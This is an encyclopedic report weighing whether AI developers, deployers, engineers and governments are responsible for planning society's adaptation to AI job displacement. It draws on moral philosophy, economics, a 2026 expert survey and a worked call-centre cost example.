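# Whether technologists are responsible for planning society's adaptation to AI automation

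## The question and what it covers

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly do work that employers have paid people to do. If they come to do most of that work, many workers will need other jobs, other income, or both, and somebody will have to design laws, institutions and payments to help them adapt. People disagree over whether the builders of AI have a duty to help design these, or whether the task belongs to employers, governments and voters.

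Two statements from June 2026 show the disagreement. On June 10, Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, announced money for research on AI and jobs along with a set of policy proposals, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that some job loss may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology and that "our responsibility is to prepare for it and respond to it." An anonymous respondent took the contrary view in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham, Noetel and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk from the same month. The respondent said that responsibility for any job losses lies with the organisation that adopts the automation, or with unions and governments, and not with the supplier.

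### The parties and the terms

In this report, a technologist is anyone who creates a technology. The word covers individual researchers and engineers, the companies that employ them, and their profession, which can all do very different things. An engineer can refuse a project or speak in public but cannot fund a retraining programme, while a professional body can write a code of conduct but cannot delay a product. A claim about what "technologists" owe therefore means little unless it is clear which of the three it concerns.

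A developer is a company that builds AI models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. A deployer is an organisation, such as a bank, hospital or call centre, that uses AI in its work and decides whether to cut jobs. Saeri and colleagues define the terms in nearly the same way, but they also count firms that build AI into products for their customers as deployers. A developer that uses its own models to write code or answer customers is also a deployer. A deployer does not always know much about the system it has bought. It remains responsible for how it uses the system, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes, but dependence on proprietary software can limit what the deployer, its workers' representatives or a regulator can inspect.

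Displacement is the loss of jobs, pay or bargaining power because machines do work that people did, so it covers more than unemployment. Most jobs combine many tasks, and an employer who automates some of them may keep the worker, cut the pay, or stop hiring beginners. These changes can be missing from national totals. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* reviews research on industrial robots that found quite different outcomes from similar machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that both employment and wages fell in the American local labour markets most exposed to robots. In Germany, Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing lost jobs without a comparable fall in total local employment, because service employment grew and fewer young people entered manufacturing. Adachi and colleagues found that cheaper robots in Japan raised employment because firms expanded their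 output.

Adaptation means the changes in law, institutions, income support and working life that a society makes to absorb job displacement. How much adaptation is needed depends on whether AI causes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles, or permanently lowers the demand for human work. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) leaves this question open. Temporary support would suit a shock but fall well short of what a permanent fall in demand requires. The outcome is also partly a matter of choice. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) attributes AI's effects on employment mainly to legal and economic conditions, corporate strategy and political decisions.

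### Five tasks that "planning" can mean

People who say that technologists should, or should not, plan for displacement often have different activities in mind. There are at least five.

| Task | What it involves | Which technologists could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Telling officials and the public that displacement may come, and how soon | Individual engineers, companies, professional bodies |
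| Measuring | Collecting and publishing data on the use of AI and its effects on work | Developers for usage; deployers hold the figures on hiring and layoffs |
| Proposing policy | Drafting or advocating laws and programmes | Any of them, though companies have a stake in the result |
| Paying | Funding research, retraining or income support, through gifts or taxes | Companies and their owners |
| Pacing the rollout | Slowing or staging release and adoption so that workers have time to adjust | Developers, and deployers alongside them, by choice or under a rule |

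A person can consistently accept some of these and reject others, because each depends on something different. A critic who thinks forecasts of job loss are worthless has a reason to discourage warnings, but might still want developers to publish usage data, since better data might improve the forecasts. Someone who objects to companies shaping welfare law can still want them to pay through taxes that an elected legislature sets. A developer could do everything on the list except slow down, arguing that its customers would go to a rival.

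Anthropic's position in June 2026 comes close to that last combination. The company publishes data on how people in different occupations use Claude, proposes policy and has committed money. It is more guarded about pacing. It would support government rules to manage the pace of displacement if disruption outpaced the economy's ability to adapt, but it considers it essential that the rules apply uniformly, because a firm that slows down alone loses the market to its competitors.

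*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which deployers face a similar difficulty. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers then spend less, which reduces every firm's revenue. Each firm still does best by automating, whatever the others do, so each would have an incentive to break a voluntary agreement to hold back. If the model is right, anyone who wants slower adoption needs a binding rule.

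Steering means directing research and deployment toward AI that raises the demand for human work. It is closely related to pacing, but concerns the direction of change rather than its speed. In August 2023, two contributors to guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, argued for steering in a commentary for the think tank Brookings. They argued that tax rules and weak unions already pushed American firms to cut labour costs, which made the choices of AI developers matter more.

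### Blame for the past and duties for the future

The word "responsible" has at least two relevant meanings. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what someone has done and whether they deserve blame for it. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something is done, whether or not one is to blame for the need. *Responsibility*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates both with a ship's captain. The captain is responsible for the ship's safety from the start of the voyage, and if the ship is wrecked, people will ask whether the captain was at fault.

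The example also connects the two ideas, since people are often blamed later for neglecting a forward-looking duty. If developers had a duty in 2026 to prepare for displacement and ignored it, workers in 2030 could fairly blame them. A duty to see to something leaves some choice in how to meet it. A developer might meet it by supporting a good law, as long as the developer also checked whether the law worked.

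Being responsible for a loss can also mean only having caused it. In the encyclopedia's example, a faulty gasket can be responsible for a car's breakdown, though a gasket has no duties. Similarly, "AI caused these layoffs" doesn't imply that a particular person or company should act unless someone adds a reason why they should.

Philosophers use the term "remedial responsibility" for a duty to put right a bad situation, which can rest on grounds other than fault. If a customer slips in a shop and breaks a vase, for example, most people would say the customer should pay something toward it, even if the fall was an accident. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to job losses. The shopkeeper has lost property, whereas a worker who loses a job because the employer bought better software has suffered a pecuniary loss, meaning a loss through changed prices or demand. Such losses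 are common in market economies.

The argument about AI and jobs is mostly about forward-looking responsibility, because most of the feared damage has not happened. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had concluded from 18 months of the company's research that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. There are early signs of trouble, such as the weaker employment growth that Anthropic cites for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations, but there is not yet much to assign blame for. The anonymous expert's remark is also forward-looking, since it concerns who should take care of the workers and does not accuse anyone of having wronged them.

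People can be held responsible in this sense without anyone being singled out as the culprit. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2006) contrasted a "liability model", under which the party at fault is responsible, with a "social connection model" for injustices that arise from large social processes. Under the second model, responsibility concerns the future more than the past. Everyone connected to the process shares it, and they can discharge it only by acting together. In the usual example, sweatshop labour, responsibility extends beyond the factory owner to everyone connected with the clothing trade.

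A single question that covers several of these meanings causes confusion. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate how responsible different parties were for addressing each of 24 AI risks, and defined responsibility as a blend of obligation, capability and causal influence. Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 to 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk, as did governments and regulators. These ratings are weak evidence that developers have a duty to plan for job losses, because a high score might reflect a belief that developers ought to act, that they can, or that they cause the harm. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. One respondent called it a category error to rate regulators as responsible for AI risks at all, comparing it to saying that judges are responsible for crimes. In this respondent's view, a regulator's job is to hold the responsible party to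 its duty.

### Moral duty, legal duty and prudence

A moral duty is something a person or company ought to do whether or not a court would enforce it. A statute, contract or court decision creates a legal duty. In the United States, for instance, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but it places no duty on the firms that sold them software. A developer could therefore comply with the Act and still face the question of whether it has a moral duty to plan for society's adaptation to automation.

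Anthropic makes both kinds of claim in its documents. It writes that AI companies with transformative returns "have an obligation" to see those returns broadly shared, a moral duty that includes Anthropic. It adds that voluntary action is no substitute for a government response that holds companies to the same standard, in effect asking legislators to make part of that duty law.

A company may also plan for displacement out of self-interest. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) described spreading public anger over AI-linked layoffs, and yard signs against data centres in the suburbs of Philadelphia. Saeri and colleagues found that experts rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable to AI risks because of liability, damage to reputation and regulation. A company acting out of self-interest may behave for a while as it would out of duty, but it has no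 reason to continue once the anger fades, and it has some reason to prefer measures that the public will notice.

Self-interest can affect warnings as well. *AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that describing AI as a force of nature that will soon cause mass unemployment obscures who is making the decisions. It argues that such talk mainly benefits companies that sell AI and employers who gain when frightened workers accept low wages. This is a reason to check a developer's warning against outside evidence, but it does not make the warning false.

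### The main policy tools

Four forms of income support come up repeatedly in the debate.

Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost their jobs part of their former wage for a limited time. An American programme dating from 1970 extends the payments when unemployment in a state is high. This is an example of a trigger, a rule fixed in advance that starts a policy when an indicator reaches a set level.

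When people find new work at lower pay, wage insurance makes up part of the difference for a limited period, up to a cap. If a scheme covered half the gap, a worker who went from $60,000 a year to $45,000 would receive $7,500 a year.

Universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, regardless of their income or whether they work. The 2023 commentary for Brookings suggested a "seed" version that would start very small and rise automatically if workers' share of income fell. Such a payment helps people support themselves but does little to slow the displacement of workers. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, it raises the minimum standard of living but doesn't change the incentive to automate.

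A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens. OpenAI included one in its 2026 policy proposals. The reasoning, as Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains it, is that if wealth increasingly goes to those who own the machines, ownership has to be broader. Anthropic calls a similar arrangement "AI sovereign wealth funds."

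Unemployment insurance and wage insurance depend on there being jobs to go back to. Basic income and a public wealth fund could still work without those jobs, though they would need far more money or capital.

### The main positions

- Anthropic holds that a developer should help prepare for displacement and help pay for the response, under rules that government applies to all firms.
- The anonymous expert holds that the duty lies with the organisations that adopt AI, or with unions and governments, and that suppliers do not share it.
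- The contributors to the Partnership on AI's guidelines hold that developers' choices influence what happens to jobs, so developers should assess those effects and steer their work accordingly.
- A view modelled on Young's would have developers, deployers, investors, customers and voters share the responsibility and meet it through collective action.
- The columnist Matt Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, holds that existing welfare programmes already contain the solutions and that productive technology makes them easier to carry out, which would leave technologists rather little to design.

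## Four grounds for holding technologists responsible

The case for a duty on technologists can be set out in six steps.

1. AI will probably displace many workers, and some of them will suffer serious losses unless laws and institutions adapt.
2. It is wrong to leave people with serious losses when others could relieve them at reasonable cost.
3. People and organisations owe more toward that relief if they contributed to the losses, foresaw them, benefited from the change that caused them, or are especially able to help.
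4. Some technologists fit one or more of these descriptions.
5. Adaptation works better when someone prepares it before the losses arrive, and technologists can do part of the preparing.
6. So some technologists owe a share of the planning.

This conclusion is only that technologists are responsible for a share of the work. It does not specify which tasks, or imply that anyone did wrong. It also depends on how bad the losses are, since a worker who finds a comparable job within a month needs little relief.

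Most of the philosophical dispute concerns the third step. The political philosopher David Miller first developed a theory of who should put a bad situation right when many parties could in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001). Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that, under Miller's "connection theory", several kinds of link to the people in need can make someone responsible, including having caused the harm, having benefited from it and being able to help. No link automatically outweighs the others. Miller writes that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them, so people have to rely on their intuitions about each case. He had nations in mind, so applying the theory to companies extends it.

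### Contribution

People who help to cause a loss usually owe more toward repairing it than bystanders do. The best-known version of this idea is the "polluter pays" principle. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) gives two reasons for accepting it: it discourages pollution, and it treats people as agents who are responsible for their harmful effects on the world, just as they can claim credit for good ones. By the same reasoning, a developer that takes credit for higher productivity at its customers' firms bears some responsibility when part of the gain comes from dismissals.

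Miller thinks polluters can be responsible for repairing damage even when they are not at fault. He imagines someone who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful. If lasting damage later comes to light, the polluter is not to blame but must still clean up or compensate the victims. Miller allows exceptions where the link between the waste and the damage is very indirect, or where the process brought large benefits to the wider community. AI developers could claim both exceptions, since an employer's decision stands between a model and a dismissal, and cheaper services help many people. But a company that advertises its product as a replacement for call-centre agents would struggle to call the link indirect, though the maker of a general-purpose model has a stronger case. The wider benefits also do not reach the dismissed agents unless somebody passes them on.

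Each developer might also say that its own model displaces few people. In an example of Miller's, ten travellers hire a single camel to carry their luggage across a desert. The early bags do the camel no harm, and it collapses only when the ninth traveller loads hers. All ten share responsibility, because the collapse was predictable and the order of loading was an accident. Miller denies that early emitters of greenhouse gases were in this position, because they knew little about the climate and their successors could have cut emissions. Developers in 2026 are closer to the travellers, since each can see what the others are releasing, although deployers still have a choice that the ninth traveller lacked.

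Young's social connection model goes further by not requiring a traceable causal path. In the clothing trade, the American retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and nobody could say which purchase led to which worker's sixteen-hour day. On Young's account, finding one party guilty does not release the others involved. If a deployer broke labour law while dismissing people, it would deserve blame, but the developer would still share responsibility for reforming the system. Those with more power over the process have more responsibility, which suggests that developers have much more than the people who ring the helpline.

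Young's model applies only to structural injustice, which exists when institutions and ordinary conduct together put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others gain. A wave of dismissals followed by quick re-employment would not qualify. She also left open, in this essay, how much each participant has to do. In *Taking responsibility responsibly*, Erck addresses that question by asking what the people responsible for an injustice must do if the goal is to actually remedy it.

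Contribution alone, though, is too broad a ground for responsibility. If a baker opens a shop with better bread and her rival across the street closes, she has contributed directly to his loss, yet few people think she owes him anything. John Stuart Mill defended competition in a similar way. Anyone who relies on this ground has to explain how automation differs from the bakery. Automation might put many more people out of work at once, and it might leave them without other work to go to.

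### Foresight

A person who can see a danger before others do seems to have a duty to examine it closely and speak up. The German philosopher Hans Jonas built an ethics on this idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984). He argued that earlier moral theories dealt mainly with neighbours and immediate effects because human action seldom reached further. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, and its power grows faster than anyone's ability to predict the results. Jonas concluded that people who hold such power must work out its distant effects and let the prospect of harm to strangers influence what they do. He modelled this on a parent's responsibility for an infant, which comes from having power over someone vulnerable and does not depend on having done wrong or getting anything in return.

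Miller holds that people deserve blame for a harmful action only if they knew or should have known that it was harmful. For greenhouse gas emissions, he dates blame from about 1985, when the risk had become common knowledge. If developers were responsible only for what they actually knew, they could avoid blame by not studying the effects of their work. Jonas's duty to investigate rules this out. A developer that has published warnings about job losses cannot claim ignorance in any case.

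Jonas also held that when the stakes are high enough, a bad forecast should count for more than a good one. This rule is hard to apply to employment because he was thinking of threats to humanity's existence or essential character, where later generations could not undo the harm, whereas governments can repair much of the damage from unemployment if they act. If the rule covered ordinary job losses, it would have counted against introducing the tractor and the automatic telephone exchange.

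Foresight also does little to establish who should pay. A meteorologist who sees a hurricane forming must warn the people on the coast, but she does not have to rebuild their houses. Foresight gives engineers and developers a good reason to warn people and to measure the effects. It becomes a reason to do more when they are also building what will cause the loss.

### Benefit

According to the beneficiary-pays principle, someone who gains from an injustice owes something to its victims, even if they did nothing wrong. Miller gives the example of a valuable picture that his grandfather stole from yours and that still hangs in his hall. Miller did not steal it, but if he knows its history and keeps it, he prolongs the injustice. Defenders of the principle add that people who condemn a wrong while keeping what they gained from it undermine their own condemnation and may help the wrong continue.

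This argument depends on the theft, and Miller points out that it fails if his grandfather took the picture because yours refused to acknowledge a debt of about the same value. A firm that lawfully ends its agents' contracts and buys software has taken nothing that belonged to them, at least on the usual view of employment. The firm has gained from a change that hurt them, but a roofer who gets plenty of work after a hailstorm also gains from other people's losses, and nobody thinks the roofer owes the homeowners compensation.

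A weaker version of the principle survives this objection. The roofer had nothing to do with the hail, whereas the savings from automation consist largely of wages that the agents no longer receive. When one change produces both the gain and the loss, it seems fair for those who take the gain to bear some of the loss. Miller similarly argues that people who claim the inherited benefits of their country's development should also accept the burdens that come with them.

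In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), the art scholar Tanya Klowden and the mathematician Terence Tao make the related argument that developers should consider whom each advance benefits and whom it harms. They hold that extreme gains for a few people that harm millions of others are morally unacceptable. Their objection is to a lopsided distribution, so how far it applies depends on who receives the gains from automation. A large part may go to customers through lower prices.

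### Capacity

If a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach should go in, no matter who let the child wander off. A rule like this has the practical advantage of making clear who should act. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, draws this point from studies of people who collapse in the street. They are more likely to get help when one passer-by is present than when six are, partly because each of the six can leave it to the rest. Someone in authority can solve this problem by assigning tasks, as can a shared norm that picks out one of the bystanders. Many groups could likewise help workers displaced by AI, including developers, employers, unions and several government departments, and each has a reason to wait for the others.

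But Miller sees an ambiguity in the idea. The most capable helper might be the most effective one or the one least burdened by helping. These may be different people, since the strongest swimmer may be terrified of the water. *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), a blog post on this passage, rejects the second reading. If two people could save the child equally well, and one is in a swimsuit while the other would ruin their work clothes, their duties seem equally strong.

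That argument is persuasive when the only loss is clothes, but the costs of planning for displacement vary much more. A developer can publish data on how customers use its models fairly cheaply. Holding back a product for a year could cost the developer its market, and would help few workers if a rival released something equivalent. It therefore makes sense to judge capacity task by task, since developers are unusually well placed to measure the use of AI, while governments are better placed to tax, legislate and pay benefits.

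A profitable oil company could fund retraining as easily as an AI developer could, but hardly anyone believes the two owe the same, which suggests that ability to pay is not all that matters. Relying on it alone might also excuse a firm that dismissed its staff and then pleaded poverty. Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, makes a similar objection to Miller's theory, which can leave the states that caused a deprivation with no duty to remedy it. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, finds capacity alone too simple a test of when a company should step in because a state has failed to. The political theorist Edward Page argues that contribution, ability to pay and benefit must be combined when dividing the costs of climate change.

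### Dividing the cost of 1,000 lost jobs

The grounds can lead to quite different answers in a single case. Suppose a call-centre firm licenses an AI model and dismisses 1,000 agents, saving $40 million a year in wages. Of this, it pays the developer $8 million, uses $20 million to cut its prices and keeps $12 million. Supporting the agents while they retrain and look for work would cost $10 million, or three months' pay each.

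| Ground | Developer | Call-centre firm | Customers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 20%, or $2 million at most | 30%, or $3 million | 50%, or $5 million | Little |
| Contribution | Perhaps $4 million | Perhaps $6 million | Almost nothing | Little |
| Foresight | Early warning about the whole industry | Notice and retraining before the dismissals | Nothing | Acting on warnings |
| Capacity | Usage data, expertise, and money if it is profitable | Severance pay, other posts | A few dollars each, through tax | Taxes, benefits and law |

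The developer's share based on benefit is an upper limit because its $8 million is revenue, before costs. If it spends $5 million on computing to handle the calls, it gains $3 million. The three parties' combined gain is then $35 million, and the developer's share falls to just under 9%, or about $860,000 of the bill.

Considering contribution removes most of the customers' share of the bill, because they only paid less for a service they were already buying and probably never heard about the dismissals. The figures in the table assume that customers pay nothing and that the two companies split the cost 40 to 60, the same proportions as before. The firm should arguably pay more, since it could have kept some agents for difficult calls or waited for others to retire. If the developer had designed and priced the product around cutting staff, some of the cost should move back to the developer.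 The facts don't determine an exact figure, and there is no algorithm for calculating one.

Foresight affects what each party should do more than how much each should pay. The firm knew which workers would lose their jobs and when. The developer knew earlier how well the model could handle calls, and it may have been selling to hundreds of call centres at once. It could therefore have warned a labour ministry about an industry-wide decline that no single employer could see. Failing to warn can also change who should pay. If six months' notice would have cut the cost of support from $10 million to $7 million, whoever withheld the notice bears much of the responsibility for the other $3 million.

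The government is also responsible on the ground of capacity, and it can collect the customers' share. If the firm has two million customers, each gained $10 a year and would owe $2.50 toward the support. Nobody could collect that by asking, but a small tax could raise it. Anyone who believes that beneficiaries should pay therefore has a strong reason to want legislation, because voluntary gifts from the developer would draw on at most 20% of the benefit in this example.

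### The engineer, the company and the profession

The developer in this example is a company, and most of a technologist's duty naturally falls on the company because it receives the fee, decides when to release a model and holds the usage data. But companies act through their employees, and each employee can easily ignore a duty that all of them share.

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article. He rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top or on the organisation as a whole. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and knew, and whether they could have acted otherwise.

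Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams write software in pieces and build on code from other companies, so when something goes wrong each contributor can blame another. She described other barriers to accountability, including people's habit of treating bugs as inevitable or blaming the computer, and criticised companies that claim ownership of software but refuse liability for what it does. In the call-centre case, the hands would include the people who labelled the training data, the engineers who trained the model, the sales team, the consultants who installed it and the managers who decided whom to dismiss.

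Interviews with people who work in AI suggest that the problem persists. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, draw on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals from 2021 and 2023. One interviewee described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with nobody fully accountable for the whole. Interviewees most often placed responsibility for harmful effects on the data. One called AI a collection of methods with no moral component and pointed to the governments that misuse it. Some interviewees, several of them developers themselves, held developers responsible on the ground that only developers know how the systems work.

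When asked about trade-offs between values such as accuracy and fairness, the interviewees consistently left the decision to other people and institutions. Even a man in a senior AI policy role described his job as informing the people who would choose. One interviewee, however, had blocked a government project to automate scholarship decisions, although his own company stood to gain from it. These interviews are only indirect evidence about displacement. Anthis and colleagues recruited volunteers through LinkedIn events and asked them about AI's effects in general, and many of the answers about responsibility concerned bias.

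An individual engineer has a narrower duty than the company. Young, following the philosopher Larry May, distinguishes collective responsibility, which a corporation can have without any particular employee having it, from shared responsibility, which each person has in part. How much an engineer must do to meet their share depends partly on what they would have to risk or give up. Miller notes that people usually understand the duty of rescue to require help only when the rescuer would risk or give up little, and one suggested benchmark is the level of risk people accept in daily life. By that standard, an engineer should put a warning in writing, and perhaps risk some unpopularity, but need not give up a livelihood.

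It is unclear how much an engineer's objection would achieve. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. They list labour displacement among the possible ethical reasons and count employee resistance as a separate factor. In the real cases they examined, however, organisations often stopped for reasons unrelated to ethics. The paper's wider list of factors includes poor data, high costs and a lack of support from senior managers. An engineer worried about job losses may have more success opposing a project that also has a commercial or technical weakness.

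Professional bodies can support engineers who would otherwise have to object alone. Brooks suggests that a shared profession can create responsibilities much as shared nationality does in Miller's theory, and cites Hegel's description of work as "a second family". Under the 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, members must contribute to human well-being, avoid harm, thoroughly evaluate the effects and risks of computer systems, and treat the public good as the central concern of their work. Leaders must also take special care with systems that become part of the infrastructure of society.

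These rules support warning and measuring, but the ACM code contains no specific duty to plan for job losses. It defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. A member who regards job losses as a normal result of competition could therefore comply without doing anything for the workers. The ACM can discipline or expel members who break the code. However, engineers can build AI models without being members or holding a licence, and the code does not bind their employers.

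## The objection that job losses are for employers and governments to handle

Many people regard job losses as a normal result of competition, so they don't hold technologists responsible for them. Firms have long replaced workers with machines, and customers have long switched to better sellers, without robbing or deceiving the people who lost out. A dismissed worker has claims on her employer, who hired her and chose to let her go, and on the government, which can tax everyone who gained. The company that sold the software has no contract with her and probably doesn't know she exists. If suppliers had to answer for every job their products replaced, the makers of tractors, spreadsheets and shipping containers would have owed support to millions of people, and some of those products might never have reached the market.

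The objection contains two claims. The first is that displacing workers through fair competition wrongs nobody. The second is that employers and governments should provide any help those workers need. Even if the first is true, the second remains open, because people who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to help if they benefited from the displacement or are able to help.

### Mill on fair competition

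John Stuart Mill gave the first claim its classic defence in *On Liberty* (1859). The book's main principle is that society may restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. Competition seems to conflict with this principle, because whoever wins a job, a contract or a place in an examination does so at the expense of others who wanted it. Mill accepted that the losers suffer, but argued that humanity does better when people pursue their aims without stopping for such losses, and that disappointed competitors therefore have "no right, either legal or moral" to escape them. He thought society should interfere only when someone wins by fraud, treachery or force.

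On this view, a developer whose chatbot does an agent's job more cheaply has not wronged the agent. The exception might still matter if, for example, the developer had trained the model on recordings of the agent's calls without her consent. She could then complain that the developer took something from her as well as outcompeting her.

Mill, a utilitarian, defended free competition because he thought it served the general interest, so his argument weakens if a particular wave of competition leaves people worse off overall. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he wrote that legislators should slow investment in machinery if it ever went so fast that it seriously reduced the funds for employing workers. Even ordinary improvements nearly always put some group out of work, and he thought a legislator could have no more legitimate concern than those workers.

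Mill denied that displaced workers have a claim against the competitor who beat them, but he thought they have a strong claim on the state. His view is close to the objection's second claim, and it also gives legislators a reason to want the usage data that developers hold.

### Losses through prices

Economists reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a dye factory pollutes a river and kills $50,000 worth of fish at a farm downstream. Nobody gains the fish that the farm loses. The factory ignores this cost when it decides how much to produce, so it produces too much, and a tax equal to the damage would correct the overproduction.

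Now suppose the river stays clean but a second fish farm opens. The first farm sells 10,000 fish a year, and the new competition pushes the price from $15 to $10. The owner again loses $50,000, but this time his customers save the same amount. People who could not afford fish at $15 also gain. This is a pecuniary loss, and taxing the new farm for it would protect one owner by making fish expensive again. A wage is also a price, so when AI pushes down the pay of call-centre agents, employers and their customers gain what the agents lose.

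Almost every economic change hurts someone, so a rule that allowed only changes with no losers would allow very few. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed looser tests. Under Kaldor's, a change is efficient if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Under Hicks's, it is efficient if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. Kaldor's example was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. The repeal cost landlords money and made bread cheaper. He thought that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question that economics could not settle.

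The call-centre firm that replaced 1,000 agents illustrates the test. The agents had been earning a total of $40 million a year. After computing costs, the firm, its customers and the developer together gained $35 million a year from replacing them.

| How long the agents are out of work | Their lost pay in the first year | First-year result | Result in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | $10 million | $25 million gain | $35 million gain |
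| One year | $40 million | $5 million loss | $35 million gain |
| Permanently | $40 million | $5 million loss | $5 million loss |

These figures leave out any value the agents place on free time and assume that those who find work earn what they did before. On these assumptions, society's gain comes from what the agents do next. If they never work again, the country gets the same telephone calls answered, spends $5 million on computing and has 1,000 idle people. The argument that job losses are harmless because others gain therefore depends on displaced workers finding something else to do.

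A change can also pass the test without the losers being paid. If the agents find work after three months, the change is efficient whether they receive $10 million or nothing. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the test is either redundant or unconvincing. It is redundant if the winners do pay, because then nobody has lost. If they don't, it is hard to see why the losers should be persuaded by the fact that the winners could have paid them.

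Defenders of the test answer that a society makes thousands of such changes, and that most people gain more often than they lose. That is plausible for someone who loses a little when a local shop closes and gains from cheaper phones and clothes. It is much less plausible for a 58-year-old agent who loses her occupation and has few working years left to benefit from changes that disrupt other people.

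The objection's answer to Sen depends on a government being able to make the winners pay, which is hard when they live in another country. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (Klinova and Korinek, 2021) traces who loses and who gains from customer-service chatbots. The displaced agents work all over the world, with large centres in the United States, India and the Philippines. The new jobs, in engineering, sales and product management, are fewer, mostly require degrees and tend to cluster in particular places. The Philippine government can pay benefits to its own displaced agents, but it has little power to tax an American developer's profits or the savings of an American bank's customers.

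### What 272 experts thought

If displaced workers have a claim to help, somebody has to provide it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked specialists who should deal with AI's harms. It used the Delphi method, in which an anonymous panel answers the same questions several times and sees the group's answers and reasons between rounds, so that members can revise their answers. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Most worked in universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at a frontier AI company. They rated only the risks they knew about, and 66 reported expertise in inequality and the quality of employment.

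The panel gave governments and developers of general-purpose models the highest median ratings for responsibility, at 4 to 5 out of 5 on nearly every risk. It gave deployers moderate to high responsibility on many risks. People affected by AI, whether or not they use it, mostly received 2 or 3. This group includes employees subject to AI decisions. One expert explained that responsibility would be misplaced on them because they lack the power to reduce the risks.

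These ratings are evidence against the idea that suppliers can leave everything to their customers, but they are weak evidence about responsibility for unemployment. The panel agreed most clearly about developers' responsibility for the safety of AI systems and for malicious use, where a developer can change the model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* assigns problems that arise from market structure and the distribution of gains to competition policy, labour protections and governance rather than to developers' safety teams, which is roughly what the objection recommends.

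The panel did take the danger to jobs seriously. It put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment by 2030 at 11%, even if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to prevent it. The category includes worse jobs and exploitative dependence on employers as well as automation. Financial losses above $100 billion could qualify as catastrophic, which one expert complained made the question badly flawed. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, their losses would reach $100 billion, but society as a whole might be flourishing. The complaint is fair, because the scale counts losses without subtracting gains. The Kaldor–Hicks test does account for gains, but not for who bears the losses.

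MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same researchers, compares AI with aviation, medicines and nuclear power, where the public is most exposed to danger but engineers, manufacturers and regulators have most of the responsibility for preventing it. The comparison does not apply easily to job losses, because aircraft makers answer for crashes, which happen when something goes wrong, while automation displaces workers when it works as intended. Nobody expected Boeing to support the ship stewards who lost their jobs when passengers began flying across the Atlantic.

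### Solar panels and coal miners

The anonymous expert who put responsibility on adopters instead of suppliers used a comparison of this second kind. The expert wrote that solar-cell manufacturers should not be responsible for lost coal-mining jobs, and that mine owners, unions or governments should take care of the miners. Likewise, the call-centre operators who adopt chatbots, rather than the chatbots' makers, should look after the call-centre agents.

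The comparison between AI developers and solar manufacturers has a lot in its favour. Both sell lawful products to willing buyers, and the job losses come through changes in demand. Governments can also handle such losses, as the expert asks. When Germany passed a law in 2020 to end coal power, it promised its mining regions up to €40 billion, and solar manufacturers contributed only as taxpayers.

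However, the expert applies two different rules. In the call centre, the duty falls on the firm that adopts the new technology. In the coal industry, the adopter is the power company that buys solar panels, and it never employed any miners. The expert instead gives the duty to the mine owner, who adopted nothing and may be close to bankruptcy. Assigning the duty to the adopter has the same result as assigning it to the employer only when one firm both buys the machine and dismisses the workers.

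AI often eliminates jobs at companies other than the ones that adopt it. A translation agency may close because its former clients now use a chatbot. The translators' employer is then bankrupt, and the thousands of businesses that adopted the chatbot owe them nothing as employers. Unless a union can help, the translators can turn only to the government.

Coal mining also differs from call-centre work because burning coal damages people's health and the climate. Replacing coal removes harms that its price never covered, which makes the miners' losses easier to justify. Call-centre work does no comparable damage, so the case for automating it has to rest on lower costs and better service.

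The comparison does show that selling a better product does not by itself oblige a supplier to compensate everyone who worked on the old one. A supplier that foresees the losses should still warn people, even if it owes them no money.

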